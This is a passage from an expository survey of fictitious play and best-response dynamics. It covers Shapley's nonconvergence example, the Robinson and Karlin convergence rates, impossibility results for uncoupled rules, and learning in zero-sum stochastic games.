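Her proof is by induction on the size of the game. Let a be the largest payoff in absolute value, and let G be the gap multiplied by the number of rounds played. Split play into blocks of m rounds. If every choice is a best response at some point in a block, no choice's accumulated payoff can be far behind the best, and G is at most 4am at the end of that block. If some choice is never a best response during a block, play in the block is the same as in a smaller game without that choice. By the induction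 hypothesis, G then grows by less than εm/2 over the block, if m is large enough for the chosen ε. After n rounds G is therefore below 4am + εn/2, so the gap is below ε once n reaches 8am/ε.

Robinson's theorem concerns frequencies only, and these may keep moving within a range of equilibrium strategies, as in Moon's result from the first section.

### Shapley's game

Mathematicians once conjectured that fictitious play converges in every game. In 1964 Shapley refuted this with a game in which each player has three choices:

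| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 wants to choose the row with the same number as player 2's column. Player 2 wants column 3 against row 1, column 1 against row 2, and column 2 against row 3. In the only equilibrium, both players make each choice a third of the time.

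Suppose play starts at (1,1) and a player with tied best responses keeps the current choice. The runs then have these lengths:

| Profile | (1,1) | (1,3) | (3,3) | (3,2) | (2,2) | (2,1) | (1,1) | (1,3) | (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 29 | 44 | 66 |

The run at (2,2) shows why the runs lengthen. Player 2 stays with column 2 as long as row 3 is player 1's most frequent choice. Player 1 has just played row 3 for 4 + 7 = 11 rounds and has never played row 2, so row 2 needs 12 rounds to overtake it. In general, a run must make up for the two runs before it, minus any head start the overtaking choice has from earlier play. From the seventh run on, the head start is the length of the run five places earlier, so 29 = 19 + 12 − 2 and 44 = 29 + 19 − 4.

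The ratio between the lengths of successive runs therefore approaches about 1.466, the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1. Each run is about ten times as long as the corresponding run one cycle, or six runs, earlier. The latest run always makes up about a third of the history, which is enough to keep shifting the frequencies. In matching pennies, run k lasts k rounds out of roughly k²/2, so each run shifts the frequencies less than the one before. In Shapley's game, the share of row 1 is 7% after 45 rounds and 64% after 118, and in the long run it swings between about 13% and 59%.

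Shapley proved the same for a class of games with the same ordering of payoffs. A run at (1,1) is followed by a run at (1,3). Let player 1's payoffs against column 1 be a₁ from row 1 and c₁ from row 3, and against column 3 be b₃ from row 1 and a₃ from row 3. During the first run, row 1 builds up a lead over row 3 of at least a₁ − c₁ per round. During the second, the lead shrinks by a₃ − b₃ per round. Player 1 switches only when the lead is gone, so the second run lasts at least (a₁ − c₁)/(a₃ − b₃) times as long as the first. If the payoffs against each choice are 2, 1 and 0, every run is at least twice as long as the one before. The argument holds however ties are broken and, with small changes, for alternating moves and continuous time.

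The duality gap argument relies on the game being zero-sum. For any two-player game, let V be the sum of what each player would earn from a best response to the other's current mixture. As before, we can derive dV/dt = S − V, where S is the players' combined payoff when both best responses are played against each other. In a zero-sum game, S is always 0 and V is the duality gap. In Shapley's game, a path that starts on the cycle visits only profiles in which one player earns 1 and the other 0, so S is 1 and V tends to 1. Play cannot approach the equilibrium, because V is 2/3 there. The players together earn 1 in every round on the cycle, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium.

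In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started fictitious play from random mixtures instead of pure choices in one game of Shapley's class, and it reached the equilibrium about a third of the time. Convergence is possible in discrete time because both players can switch in the same round. If they repeat (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1), their frequencies approach one third each, although both earn 0 in every round. In continuous time, they would have to become indifferent at the same instant, which happens only from a thin set of starting points.

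*On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) shows that fictitious play can fail even in games where the players want to coordinate. Shapley had thought it could fail only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. In one of the paper's examples, where each player has eight choices, play can cycle through (1,2), (2,1), (3,4), (4,3), (5,6) and (6,5) without the players ever matching. Players who gradually forget the past and make small random errors coordinate in the long run with probability one.

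Forgetting also changes the outcome in games like Shapley's. Hopkins and co-authors (2008) studied players who put more weight on recent rounds. In many games with unstable mixed equilibria, the time average of their play converges even though their beliefs keep cycling. That average may be close enough to the equilibrium to be mistaken for it, or it may be far away.

### Two choices for one player, and the effect of ties

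Fictitious play converges much more widely if one player has only two choices. In a two-by-two game without ties, each player either always prefers the same choice or changes preference when the other player's mixture crosses a threshold. A player who always prefers one choice keeps playing it, and the opponent learns the best response to it. If both players have thresholds, the choices can be labelled so that player 1 has the same best responses as a player who earns (p − p*)(q − q*), where p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 put on their first choices, and p* and q* are the thresholds. Player 2 then has the same best responses as a player who earns either that amount or its negative. The game therefore has the same best responses as an identical-interest game or a zero-sum game, and fictitious play converges in both. Monderer and Sela (1997), in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling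 Conditions*, credit this argument to Monderer and Shapley.

Ties in the payoff table can prevent fictitious play from converging. Koichi Miyasawa proved in 1961 that it converges in two-by-two games, but he assumed a particular rule for breaking ties. Monderer and Sela (1996), in *A 2×2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property*, dropped the rule and gave an example that does not converge. Robinson's theorem holds without such a rule, so in a zero-sum game the frequencies approach equilibrium however ties are broken.

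Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, extended the result to any number of choices for the other player, proving that continuous fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every two-by-n game in which no player is indifferent between two choices against a pure choice of the opponent. The proof reduces play to a point in a plane. The horizontal coordinate is the probability that player 1, who has two choices, plays choice 1, and the vertical coordinate is choice 1's expected payoff minus choice 2's against player 2's mixture.

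The point moves right above the horizontal axis and left below it. Paths in this plane cannot cross, so a path that does not converge must approach a closed loop made of straight edges. Berger used similar triangles to show that if a loop with six or more edges exists, so does one with two fewer edges. He also showed that no loop can have four edges, so no loop exists and every path converges. He added that the result extends to play in rounds, but he left out the calculations because they are long and add little.

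When each player has three choices, the location of the equilibrium gives some guidance on whether fictitious play converges. Wu and colleagues solve for the mixture of each player's choices that would make the opponent indifferent among all three of their own. If the solutions for both players include negative probabilities, fictitious play converges. Shapley's game does not meet this condition, because the solution gives every choice a probability of one third.

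Monderer and Sela show that in any two-player game without ties, a player who switches in fictitious play must get a higher payoff from the new choice than from the old one against the opponent's latest choice, because the latest round is the only new evidence since the old choice was best. It follows that once fictitious play reaches a pure equilibrium, it stays there. The result also gives a further test for convergence. An arrow runs from one profile to another whenever one or both players change their choices and each player who changes would gain if the other stayed put. If these arrows form no cycle, fictitious play must settle at a pure equilibrium. The test is so strict that even the small coordination game from the first section fails it, because both players can keep switching between (A,B) and (B,A).

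### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Neither best-response dynamics nor fictitious play requires players to know each other's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled and prove that none of them can work in general. Their theorem concerns rules of the form dx/dt = F(x) and says that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

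- Each player's velocity depends only on the current profile and that player's own payoff function.
- The velocity is a continuously differentiable function of the profile.
- The rule applies to a family of games that have exactly one equilibrium each, and the family contains all games close to a certain game Γ₀.
- In each of these games, play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point.
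- Near the equilibrium the linear approximation of the rule is stable, meaning that all eigenvalues of its matrix of derivatives have negative real parts.

Γ₀ can be a game with three players who each have two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2. A small change in player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability to a nearby value y and leaves the other two at 1/2, so a rule that works must not change player 1's strategy at (y, 1/2, 1/2).

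Player 1 does not see player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay still at that profile in Γ₀. Since this holds for every y near 1/2, player 1 does not move back toward 1/2 when the others are there. The same applies to the other players, so the diagonal of the matrix of derivatives is zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

Hart and Mas-Colell show that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, whether or not players try to raise their payoffs. Their theorem does not cover best-response dynamics, which is uncoupled but not smooth, because its velocity jumps when a best response changes. Shapley's game shows separately that best-response dynamics can fail to converge.

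The theorem does not apply to some restricted classes of games, such as zero-sum games, where players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's. Some uncoupled rules converge not to Nash equilibria but to correlated equilibria, in which players may condition their choices on a shared signal. Randomness and memory also help, and Hart and Mas-Colell combined them in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* to obtain the two-round rules mentioned in the section on finite games.

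### Rules that may use everything

Even rules that use all players' payoffs face limits. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, consider any deterministic rule under which the current profile alone determines future play, and the position at each later time depends continuously on the start. They ask that the chain recurrent points be exactly the equilibria. A profile is chain recurrent if play can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps, so the requirement excludes cycles and paths that abandon an equilibrium. They prove that no rule achieves this in the following game, which they take from Kohlberg and Mertens:

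| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop of six segments. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all mixed strategy profiles does not, a continuous flow cannot draw the whole space into the loop, much as one cannot push a disc onto its rim without tearing it. Trajectories from some starting points must therefore stay away from the equilibria.

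With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the same obstacle remains for approximate equilibria in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, for ε up to about 0.09. For smaller values of ε, such as 0.03, it also affects every game sufficiently close to this one.

Games with such exact ties are rare, and Milionis and colleagues show that a suitable rule exists in all nondegenerate games. The rule picks one equilibrium in advance and moves play straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the total that players could gain by switching strategies. At any other equilibrium this gain is zero, so play that starts there stays. However, the rule requires finding the chosen equilibrium first, and computer scientists know of no efficient method that does so in every game.

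Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that if a rule converges to equilibrium in every game and a computer can efficiently calculate its next step at every profile, then a computer can also find equilibria efficiently (P = PPAD). The conjecture does not follow from the difficulty of finding equilibria, because the rule could take exponentially many steps.

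They prove the conjecture for the straight-line rule. The direction of motion at any point defines a line that contains an equilibrium, and they give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. Efficient steps would therefore yield an efficient way to compute an equilibrium. They also prove that no rule can have both efficient steps and an efficiently computable function that decreases along every path, as the duality gap does in zero-sum games, unless the complexity classes PPAD and CLS are equal. They leave the general conjecture open, and their analysis suggests that proofs treating the rule as a black box, the usual kind in this area, are unlikely to settle it.

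## How fast fictitious play converges in zero-sum games

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the duality gap of fictitious play tends to zero in every finite zero-sum game, but the proof gives only a slow rate. Harold Shapiro showed in 1958 that if the players have m and n choices, the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). If the constant were 1, this bound would guarantee a gap of 0.01 in a ten-by-ten game only after 10³⁶ rounds.

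The exponent comes from Robinson's induction on the size of the game, which bounds G, the gap multiplied by the number of rounds. If the t rounds are split into blocks of length b, G is at most of order b plus the amount it gains in blocks that play out like a smaller game. If each of those blocks adds at most order b^(1−1/s), G is at most of order b + t·b^(−1/s), because there are t/b blocks. Setting b = t^(s/(s+1)) makes the two terms equal, so the gap is at most of order t^(−1/(s+1)). Each additional choice for either player therefore raises s by one.

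Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap falls as t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, whatever its size. At that rate, again with a constant of 1, ten thousand rounds are enough for a gap of 0.01. Simulations usually show a rate close to t^(−1/2), and several related learning rules provably achieve Karlin's rate.

### Where the square root comes from

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −1. The game is symmetric, so if both players start with the same choice and break ties the same way, they make the same choice in every round. A choice's score is the total payoff it would have earned against all the opponent's past choices, and each player picks the choice with the highest score. If the highest score after t rounds is H, the duality gap is 2H/t.

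The table shows the first 36 rounds when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Wang (2025) gives the general pattern in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. Each run is two rounds longer than the one before.

| Choice | Rounds in the run | Total rounds | Scores of rock, paper, scissors | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
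| Paper | 3 | 4 | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Scissors | 5 | 9 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| Rock | 7 | 16 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| Paper | 9 | 25 | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| Scissors | 11 | 36 | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

While the players choose paper, paper's score stays the same because paper draws against itself. Scissors gains 1 per round and rock loses 1. The three scores always add up to zero, so at the start of a run two of them are near H and the third is near −2H. The next choice has the third score and must gain about 3H to take the lead, so the run lasts about 3H rounds.

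Three runs together raise H by 2. The number of rounds therefore grows with the square of H, and the gap after t rounds is about 4/(3√t). The gap reaches 0.01 after roughly 18,000 rounds.

### Why play in rounds is slower than continuous time

In continuous time, G stays constant because a player switches at the exact moment two choices tie, so the gap falls as 1/t. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) compares G to the energy of a frictionless physical system.

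Players who move in rounds usually switch too late. After 15 rounds of the example, rock and paper tie at 2. The tie rule picks rock again, which raises paper's score to 3 and also raises H. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, note that G never falls when players move in rounds. It rises only when a best response changes, and then by a limited amount. The gap is therefore at most of order N/t, where N is the number of changes so far. In rock-paper-scissors, N grows as √t.

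The overshoot disappears if the tie rule makes both players switch as soon as another choice ties with their current one. Every run after the first two then lasts three rounds, H stays at 1, and the gap is 2/t. This works because the payoffs are whole numbers, so the scores meet exactly. With less regular payoffs, scores generally pass each other between rounds without tying.

Christopher Harris, who proved the 1/t rate for continuous time in 1998, claimed that it also holds for play in rounds. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, report that extending the result to rounds was harder than his claim implied. Abernethy and colleagues (2019) give a counterexample, a family of games in which the gap falls no faster than t^(−1/2) under a fixed tie-breaking rule.

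### Slowing play down by breaking ties

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, used a game in which player 1 earns 1 from player 2 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Player 1 therefore picks whatever player 2 has chosen most often, and player 2 picks whatever player 1 has chosen least often. With n choices each, the gap can fall as slowly as t^(−1/n) if the players break every tie in the way that slows convergence most. With ten choices each and a constant factor of 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 10²⁰ rounds.

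With three choices, the slow path repeats these steps:

1. Player 1 has made all three choices equally often, and player 2 has made choice 3 most often.
2. Player 1 repeats choice 3, while player 2 plays choices 1 and 2 until all three of player 2's counts are equal.
3. Player 2 now avoids choice 3, because player 1 has made it most often. Player 1 can avoid it too, because player 2's counts are tied. Both play only choices 1 and 2, as if they had just begun a two-choice game, until player 1's counts are equal again.

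In the third step, G rises by as much as it would in a new two-choice game. G rises fastest at the start of such a game, so frequent restarts keep it rising quickly. To slow play further, Daskalakis and Pan put the three-choice path inside a four-choice game, and so on.

The slow path occurs only when there are ties and the players break them differently at different times. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguished two versions of Karlin's conjecture. They had refuted the strong version, which allows any way of breaking ties, but not the weak version, in which players break ties in a fixed order or at random. In their simulations with random tie-breaking, fictitious play seemed to converge at the square-root rate even in the games from their counterexample.

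### Slow play without ties

Wang refuted the weak version in 2025 with a ten-choice game that has no ties after the first round. Nine of the choices form three blocks of rock-paper-scissors. Each block also earns a little against one other block and loses a little to the third, so the blocks also play rock-paper-scissors with each other.

In phase k, both players stay in one block and follow the ordinary rock-paper-scissors path from about round (6k)² to about round (12k)². Meanwhile, the next block's scores climb, and it takes the lead just as the phase ends. The payoffs between blocks also change the scores within the resting blocks. When play returns to a block, its scores match an earlier point on the path than where play left it, so the players repeat a stretch in which H rises relatively fast.

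Phase k lasts about 108k² rounds and raises H by about 4k. After k phases, H is about 2k² and the total number of rounds t is about 36k³, so the gap is of order t^(−1/3). Both players make the tenth choice only in the first round, to create the right initial scores. If a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, Wang's formulas give a gap of 0.01 after about 110,000 rounds, six times as many as in rock-paper-scissors alone.

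In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026) proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k + 1)² − 5 choices per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k). Again, there are no ties after the first round. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. A team at Google independently found a similar result.

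The construction is recursive and starts from rock-paper-scissors. Given a game with rate t^(−1/k), it keeps all the payoffs and adds one "endpoint" choice and two groups of k + 1 "reset" choices. Play in the larger game then goes through phases numbered by q:

1. Both players follow a long stretch of the smaller game's path. It lasts on the order of qᵏ rounds and raises H by an amount of order qᵏ⁻¹.
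2. The endpoint choice takes the lead when the stretch ends, and both players make it once. Its payoffs copy those of an old choice, plus a term that counts down what remains of the stretch.
3. The players go through the reset choices in order. The first group lowers the scores of all the old choices and the second group raises them again. The old scores end up in the same relation to one another as near the beginning of the stretch, but at a higher level.
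4. The next phase begins, only slightly further along the old path than the last one did.

After q phases, H is of order qᵏ and t is of order qᵏ⁺¹, so the gap is of order 1/q, or equivalently t^(−1/(k+1)). The next round of the construction can then start from the larger game.

The construction is difficult because the payoffs must stay fixed while the phases grow without limit. The payoffs between old and reset choices must restore the old scores during the reset and keep the reset choices out of the lead during the stretch. Because one choice's gain against another is the other's loss, the same payoffs must meet both requirements. Abernethy and colleagues (2026) write the scores and run lengths as polynomials in q, which reduces the requirements for all phases to a finite set of equations. A final "setup" choice, made only in the first round, creates the initial scores and includes small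 bonuses that prevent later ties.

The table converts the rates into numbers of rounds. The third column assumes that the gap is exactly t^(−1/k). The last column gives the constant that multiplies t^(−1/k) in the constructed games, with payoffs scaled so that the largest is 1.

| k | Choices per player | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 with constant 1 | Constant in the constructed game |
|---|---|---|---|
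| 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 million | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 4 | 20 | 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶ |
| 5 | 31 | 10 billion | 1 × 10⁻³¹⁶ |

The constants are so small that fictitious play is not slow on these games in practice. In the game for k = 3, the setup choice has payoffs of up to about three million, while no other payoff exceeds 7.5. After scaling, the first round accounts for almost all of H early on, so the gap is roughly 2/t at first and reaches 0.01 after about 200 rounds. In the game for k = 4, the first phase alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds.

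Once the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), halving it takes 2ᵏ times as many rounds, whatever the constant. No single exponent gives a guarantee for every zero-sum game, even if ties are excluded. It is still unknown how slowly play can converge in a game of a given size. With n choices per player, the exponent is about 1/√n in the new games, while Robinson's proof guarantees only 1/(2n − 2).

### Games where the square root holds

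Robinson's bound gives Karlin's rate for two-by-two games, where m + n − 2 = 2. For larger games, researchers have proved Karlin's rate only for particular payoff structures.

In a diagonal game, one player pays the other only when their choices match, and the amount may depend on the choice. Abernethy and colleagues proved in 2019 that if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference, the gap after t rounds is at most of order a/√t, where a is the largest payment. This bound does not depend on the number of choices. The result covers the game that Daskalakis and Pan used, so the slow convergence they found depends on how the players break ties.

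The proof divides play into pairs of phases. Each pair raises G by at most a constant and lasts at least as many rounds as the value of G at its start. If G rises by a constant c every time, it is about cs after s pairs, and those pairs last on the order of cs² rounds. G then grows as the square root of time, for the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that Karlin's square-root rate also holds in rock-paper-scissors games with more strategies. In these games, n strategies form a ring in which each one beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest, and the stakes may differ from pair to pair. The result holds for any tie-breaking rule, provided that both players use the same rule and start from the same strategy.

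Karlin's conjecture is still open for games with random payoffs, but simulations by Daskalakis and Pan, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, suggest that the conjectured rate holds. It is reasonable to expect this rate in a game with no special structure, but it is not guaranteed.

### Faster variants

Players can guarantee Karlin's rate in every zero-sum game, with or without ties, by using a method such as "follow the regularised leader" instead of always picking the choice with the highest score. In this method, each player chooses the mixed strategy with the highest score minus a penalty for putting too much weight on a few choices. If the players plan to play t rounds and weight the penalty in proportion to √t, the gap at the end is of order t^(−1/2).

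Markakis and Santorinaios instead change the step size, which is 1/(t + 1) in ordinary fictitious play. Their method, Almost Greedy Fictitious Play, chooses the step size between a small minimum δ and 1 that gives the smallest duality gap.

The minimum step size prevents the method from getting stuck. Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors. Their best response is paper, and the step that minimizes the gap is 2/3, which gives one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are now equally good responses. If the tie rule picks paper, any further step towards it increases the gap, so a fully greedy method would stay there. A forced small step towards paper makes scissors the only best response, so the method then moves towards scissors.

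In 50-by-50 games with random payoffs, the gap fell roughly as 50/t. Reaching a gap of 0.0001 took about 4 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. The method stops improving at a gap that depends on δ. In rock-paper-scissors with δ = 0.0001, this happened just below 0.01.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Markakis and Santorinaios state a rate of order 1/(κt), where κ depends on the ratio of the best choice's lead over the others to the size of the gap. They could not bound κ. They also define κ as the largest value this ratio can take, but the proof needs the ratio to stay above κ throughout. The 1/t rate therefore holds only if the ratio does not come close to zero along the path.

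The method also needs the whole payoff table and both players' strategies to choose a step, so it can compute an equilibrium but doesn't describe how two independent players might learn one.

### Frequencies that never settle

The players' frequencies need not converge even if the gap shrinks. In the first section's example with two rows and three columns, playing the top row with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is an equilibrium strategy for player 1.

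While player 1's share of top rows is inside this range, player 2 picks the third column. That column gives the same payoff in both rows, so it does not change which row has the higher score, and player 1 keeps picking the same row. The share therefore moves across the whole range and out the other end before player 2 switches to another column. That switch makes player 1 change rows, and the share moves back.

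Moving the share from 1/4 to 3/4 triples the length of the history, so each crossing takes about twice as many rounds as all the play before it. The swings never get smaller, but player 2 leaves the third column only a few times per crossing, so the duality gap falls at a rate of about (log t)/t, much faster than Karlin's rate.

By Moon's theorem from the first section, no tie-breaking rule makes a player's frequencies settle in a game without strictly dominated choices if the player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size and each of them uses all the player's choices. A region of positive size is, for example, an interval when the player has two choices or an area when the player has three.

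The player must also start outside the region or without any history. The argument just given applies inside the region. At its edge, the opponent's occasional departures from the equilibrium choice never help all the player's choices equally, so some choice keeps falling behind and goes unused for longer and longer stretches. The frequencies therefore cannot settle at a point, because that would require every choice to appear regularly.

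If the equilibrium strategies form a line inside a larger set of mixtures, it is unclear whether the frequencies of play settle at one equilibrium. In Moon's simulations of a game with three rows, some runs seemed to settle near the middle of the line and others kept drifting. If the equilibrium is unique, Robinson's theorem implies that the frequencies converge to it. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution almost always give a unique equilibrium, but hand-written payoffs with repeated numbers often do not.

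### When to stop

Small changes in the frequencies are not a reliable sign that fictitious play has nearly solved a game. Each round changes a player's frequencies by at most about 1/t, so the changes become tiny even when play is far from equilibrium, as in Shapley's game. A stricter test, which requires the frequencies to stay put over a long stretch, may never be met, as Moon's result shows.

It is better to stop when the duality gap falls below a chosen tolerance, because the gap bounds both how much either player could still gain by switching strategies and the error in the estimated value of the game. The tolerance should be a fraction of the payoff range, because multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the gap by ten. The gap can rise from one round to the next, so it makes sense to keep the pair of strategies with the smallest gap so far.

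Measuring the gap adds almost no work, since fictitious play already requires both players' scores. The gap is the sum of the two players' highest scores, each measured in that player's own payoffs, divided by the number of rounds. Two separate players could compute it by exchanging one number each. Moon points out that players who know only which of their choices did best, and not the payoffs themselves, cannot check whether they have reached equilibrium.

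The gap can also be small, with payoffs close to the value of the game, long before either player makes any choice that belongs to an equilibrium. Felix Brandt, Felix Fischer and Paul Harrenstein showed in 2010 that fictitious play may need exponentially many rounds, relative to the size of the game's description, to reach the first such choice.

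## Zero-sum stochastic games

In the last two sections, players faced the same payoffs in every round. In a stochastic game, their choices also affect which game they play next, so a choice with a high payoff now may lead to a worse position later. Players who respond only to current payoffs ignore this. To take it into account, they need some estimate of what each position is worth.

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Such a game has a finite set of states. In each round, both players see the current state s and choose actions at the same time. In the zero-sum case, player 2 pays player 1 an amount r(s, a) that depends on the state and the pair of actions a. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Player 1 wants to maximise the expected value of

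(1 − δ)(r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …),

where rₙ is the payoff in round n, and player 2 wants to minimise it. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the players care about later rounds. The factor 1 − δ puts the total on the scale of a single round, so a constant payoff of r is worth r.

A stationary strategy assigns each state one mixed action, which the player uses whenever the game is in that state. Shapley proved that every state s has a value Val(s). Starting from s, player 1 has a stationary strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least Val(s), and player 2 has one that keeps player 1's expected payoff to at most Val(s).

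### Auxiliary games

Suppose a game has two states, M and R. In M, each player picks A or B. Player 2 pays 3 if both pick A, 7 if both pick B, and nothing if they differ. After (B,B), the game moves to R for one round, in which neither player has a choice and nobody pays, and then returns to M. After any other outcome, the game stays in M. The discount factor is 1/2.

Shapley's method starts from a continuation payoff u(s) for each state, which is a guess at what the state is worth. The guesses turn each state into an ordinary one-shot game, the auxiliary game. Its payoffs are

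f(s) = (1 − δ)r(s, x) + δ Σ P(s′ | s, x)u(s′) (summed over the next states s′),

where x is the pair of mixtures that the players use in state s. With guesses of 2 for M and 1 for R, the auxiliary game in M is as follows:

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 2.5 | 1 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | 1 | 4 |

In equilibrium, both players pick B a third of the time, and the value is 2. The auxiliary game in R has only one outcome, which is worth half of 2, or 1. The values of the auxiliary games therefore equal the guesses. Shapley proved that every zero-sum stochastic game has exactly one set of guesses with this property, and that these are the values of the states. If the game in M lasted only one round, both players would pick B 30% of the time. They pick it slightly more often here because the free round in R makes (B,B) less bad for player 2.

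Shapley's method finds the values by repeatedly replacing each guess with the value of its auxiliary game. With initial guesses of zero, the largest error in the example falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.48 and 0.24. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most δ, because the guesses enter the auxiliary payoffs with weight δ. If every guess is off by at most e, every auxiliary payoff is off by at most δe, and so is the value of each auxiliary game.

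This method requires a full solution of every auxiliary game in every round. Best-response dynamics would let players learn the values without solving anything.

### Why one-shot results do not carry over

The duality gap proof for one-shot games relies on payoffs that are linear in each player's mixture. In a stochastic game, the discounted payoff isn't linear in a stationary strategy, even with only one player. Leslie and colleagues show this with a player who starts in a good state. Action a pays 0 and keeps the player there. Action b pays 1 but leads, with probability 1/2, to a bad state that costs the player 4 in every round forever. If the player picks b with probability ρ at each visit to the good state, the discounted payoff is

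U(ρ) = (1 − 3δ)ρ / (1 − δ + δρ/2).

With δ = 1/2, this payoff is 0 for a player who never picks b, −0.67 for one who always does, and −0.4 for one who tosses a fair coin in every round. A player who tosses the coin once and keeps the result forever expects the average of the first two payoffs, −0.33. Tossing in every round is worse because even a player whose first toss gives a risks picking b in later rounds. The payoff is convex in ρ whenever δ is above 1/3.

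Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin extended the convergence proof to games with curved payoffs, but only to those where player 1's payoff is concave in player 1's strategy and convex in player 2's. The example violates this condition.

Another idea is to treat each plan that assigns one action to every state as a single choice in a large one-shot game. That game is zero-sum, so best-response dynamics converge in it. But a player who mixes over plans randomizes only once, before play begins, so the result need not be an equilibrium in stationary strategies.

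Players could also compute the exact future payoff of the current strategies and use it to best-respond in each state. Steven Perkins proved in 2013 that this rule converges if the players are sufficiently impatient, meaning that δ is small enough. As of 2020, no proof covered more patient players.

### Strategies that move faster than continuation payoffs

Leslie and colleagues let the players learn the continuation payoffs separately. While these stay fixed, the auxiliary payoffs are linear in each player's mixture, as in a one-shot game. From time t = 1, the dynamics follow two rules in every state:

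du(s)/dt = (f(s) − u(s))/t

dx(s)/dt ∈ BR(s) − x(s)

Here BR(s) is the set of best responses in the auxiliary game at s. Under the first rule, u(s) is the average of the auxiliary payoffs so far, counting the initial guess as one unit of time. Both players use the same u. The second rule is the usual continuous-time best-response dynamics.

The strategies move at a constant speed while the continuation payoffs slow down, so the players have more and more time to learn each auxiliary game before it changes. The proof that play converges turns this into four steps:

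1. The initial guesses must lie between the lowest and the highest payoff in the game. Then f and u always stay in that range, whose width we can call W. The continuation payoffs therefore change at a rate of at most W/t.
2. If u were fixed, the duality gap w(s) of each auxiliary game would fall at the rate w(s), as in a one-shot game. A change of ε in the continuation payoffs changes the gap by at most 2δε. It follows that dw/dt ≤ −w + 2δW/t, so every gap shrinks to the order of 1/t.
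3. Let e be the largest error in u, compared with the true values. The value of each auxiliary game is within δe of Val(s), and f(s) is within w(s) of the value of the auxiliary game. In the state with the largest error, u moves towards f, so de/dt ≤ (w − (1 − δ)e)/t, where w is now the largest gap. Since w tends to zero and 1/t adds up to infinity over time, e tends to zero.
4. The strategies approach the equilibria of auxiliary games whose continuation payoffs approach the true values. Shapley showed that strategies which are optimal in those limiting games are optimal in the stochastic game.

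In step 3, Leslie and colleagues shorten the proof by comparing u with the values of the current auxiliary games instead of the true values. They adapt a proof by Guillaume Vigeral, who showed in 2010 that u converges if it moves towards the exact values of the auxiliary games. Only step 2 uses the fact that players best-respond, so the same proof covers any other rule that closes the gaps while the auxiliary games change slowly.

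### How fast the continuation payoffs converge

Leslie and colleagues also state that u approaches the true values at rate 1/t. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that convergence is usually much slower.

Consider a game with one state, one action per player and a payoff of r. The auxiliary payoff is (1 − δ)r + δu, so the first rule becomes

du/dt = (1 − δ)(r − u)/t.

The error falls as t^(−(1−δ)) because u moves towards a target that already contains most of u's own error. With δ = 0.9, the target removes only a tenth of the error, and t must grow by a factor of ten billion to reduce the error tenfold.

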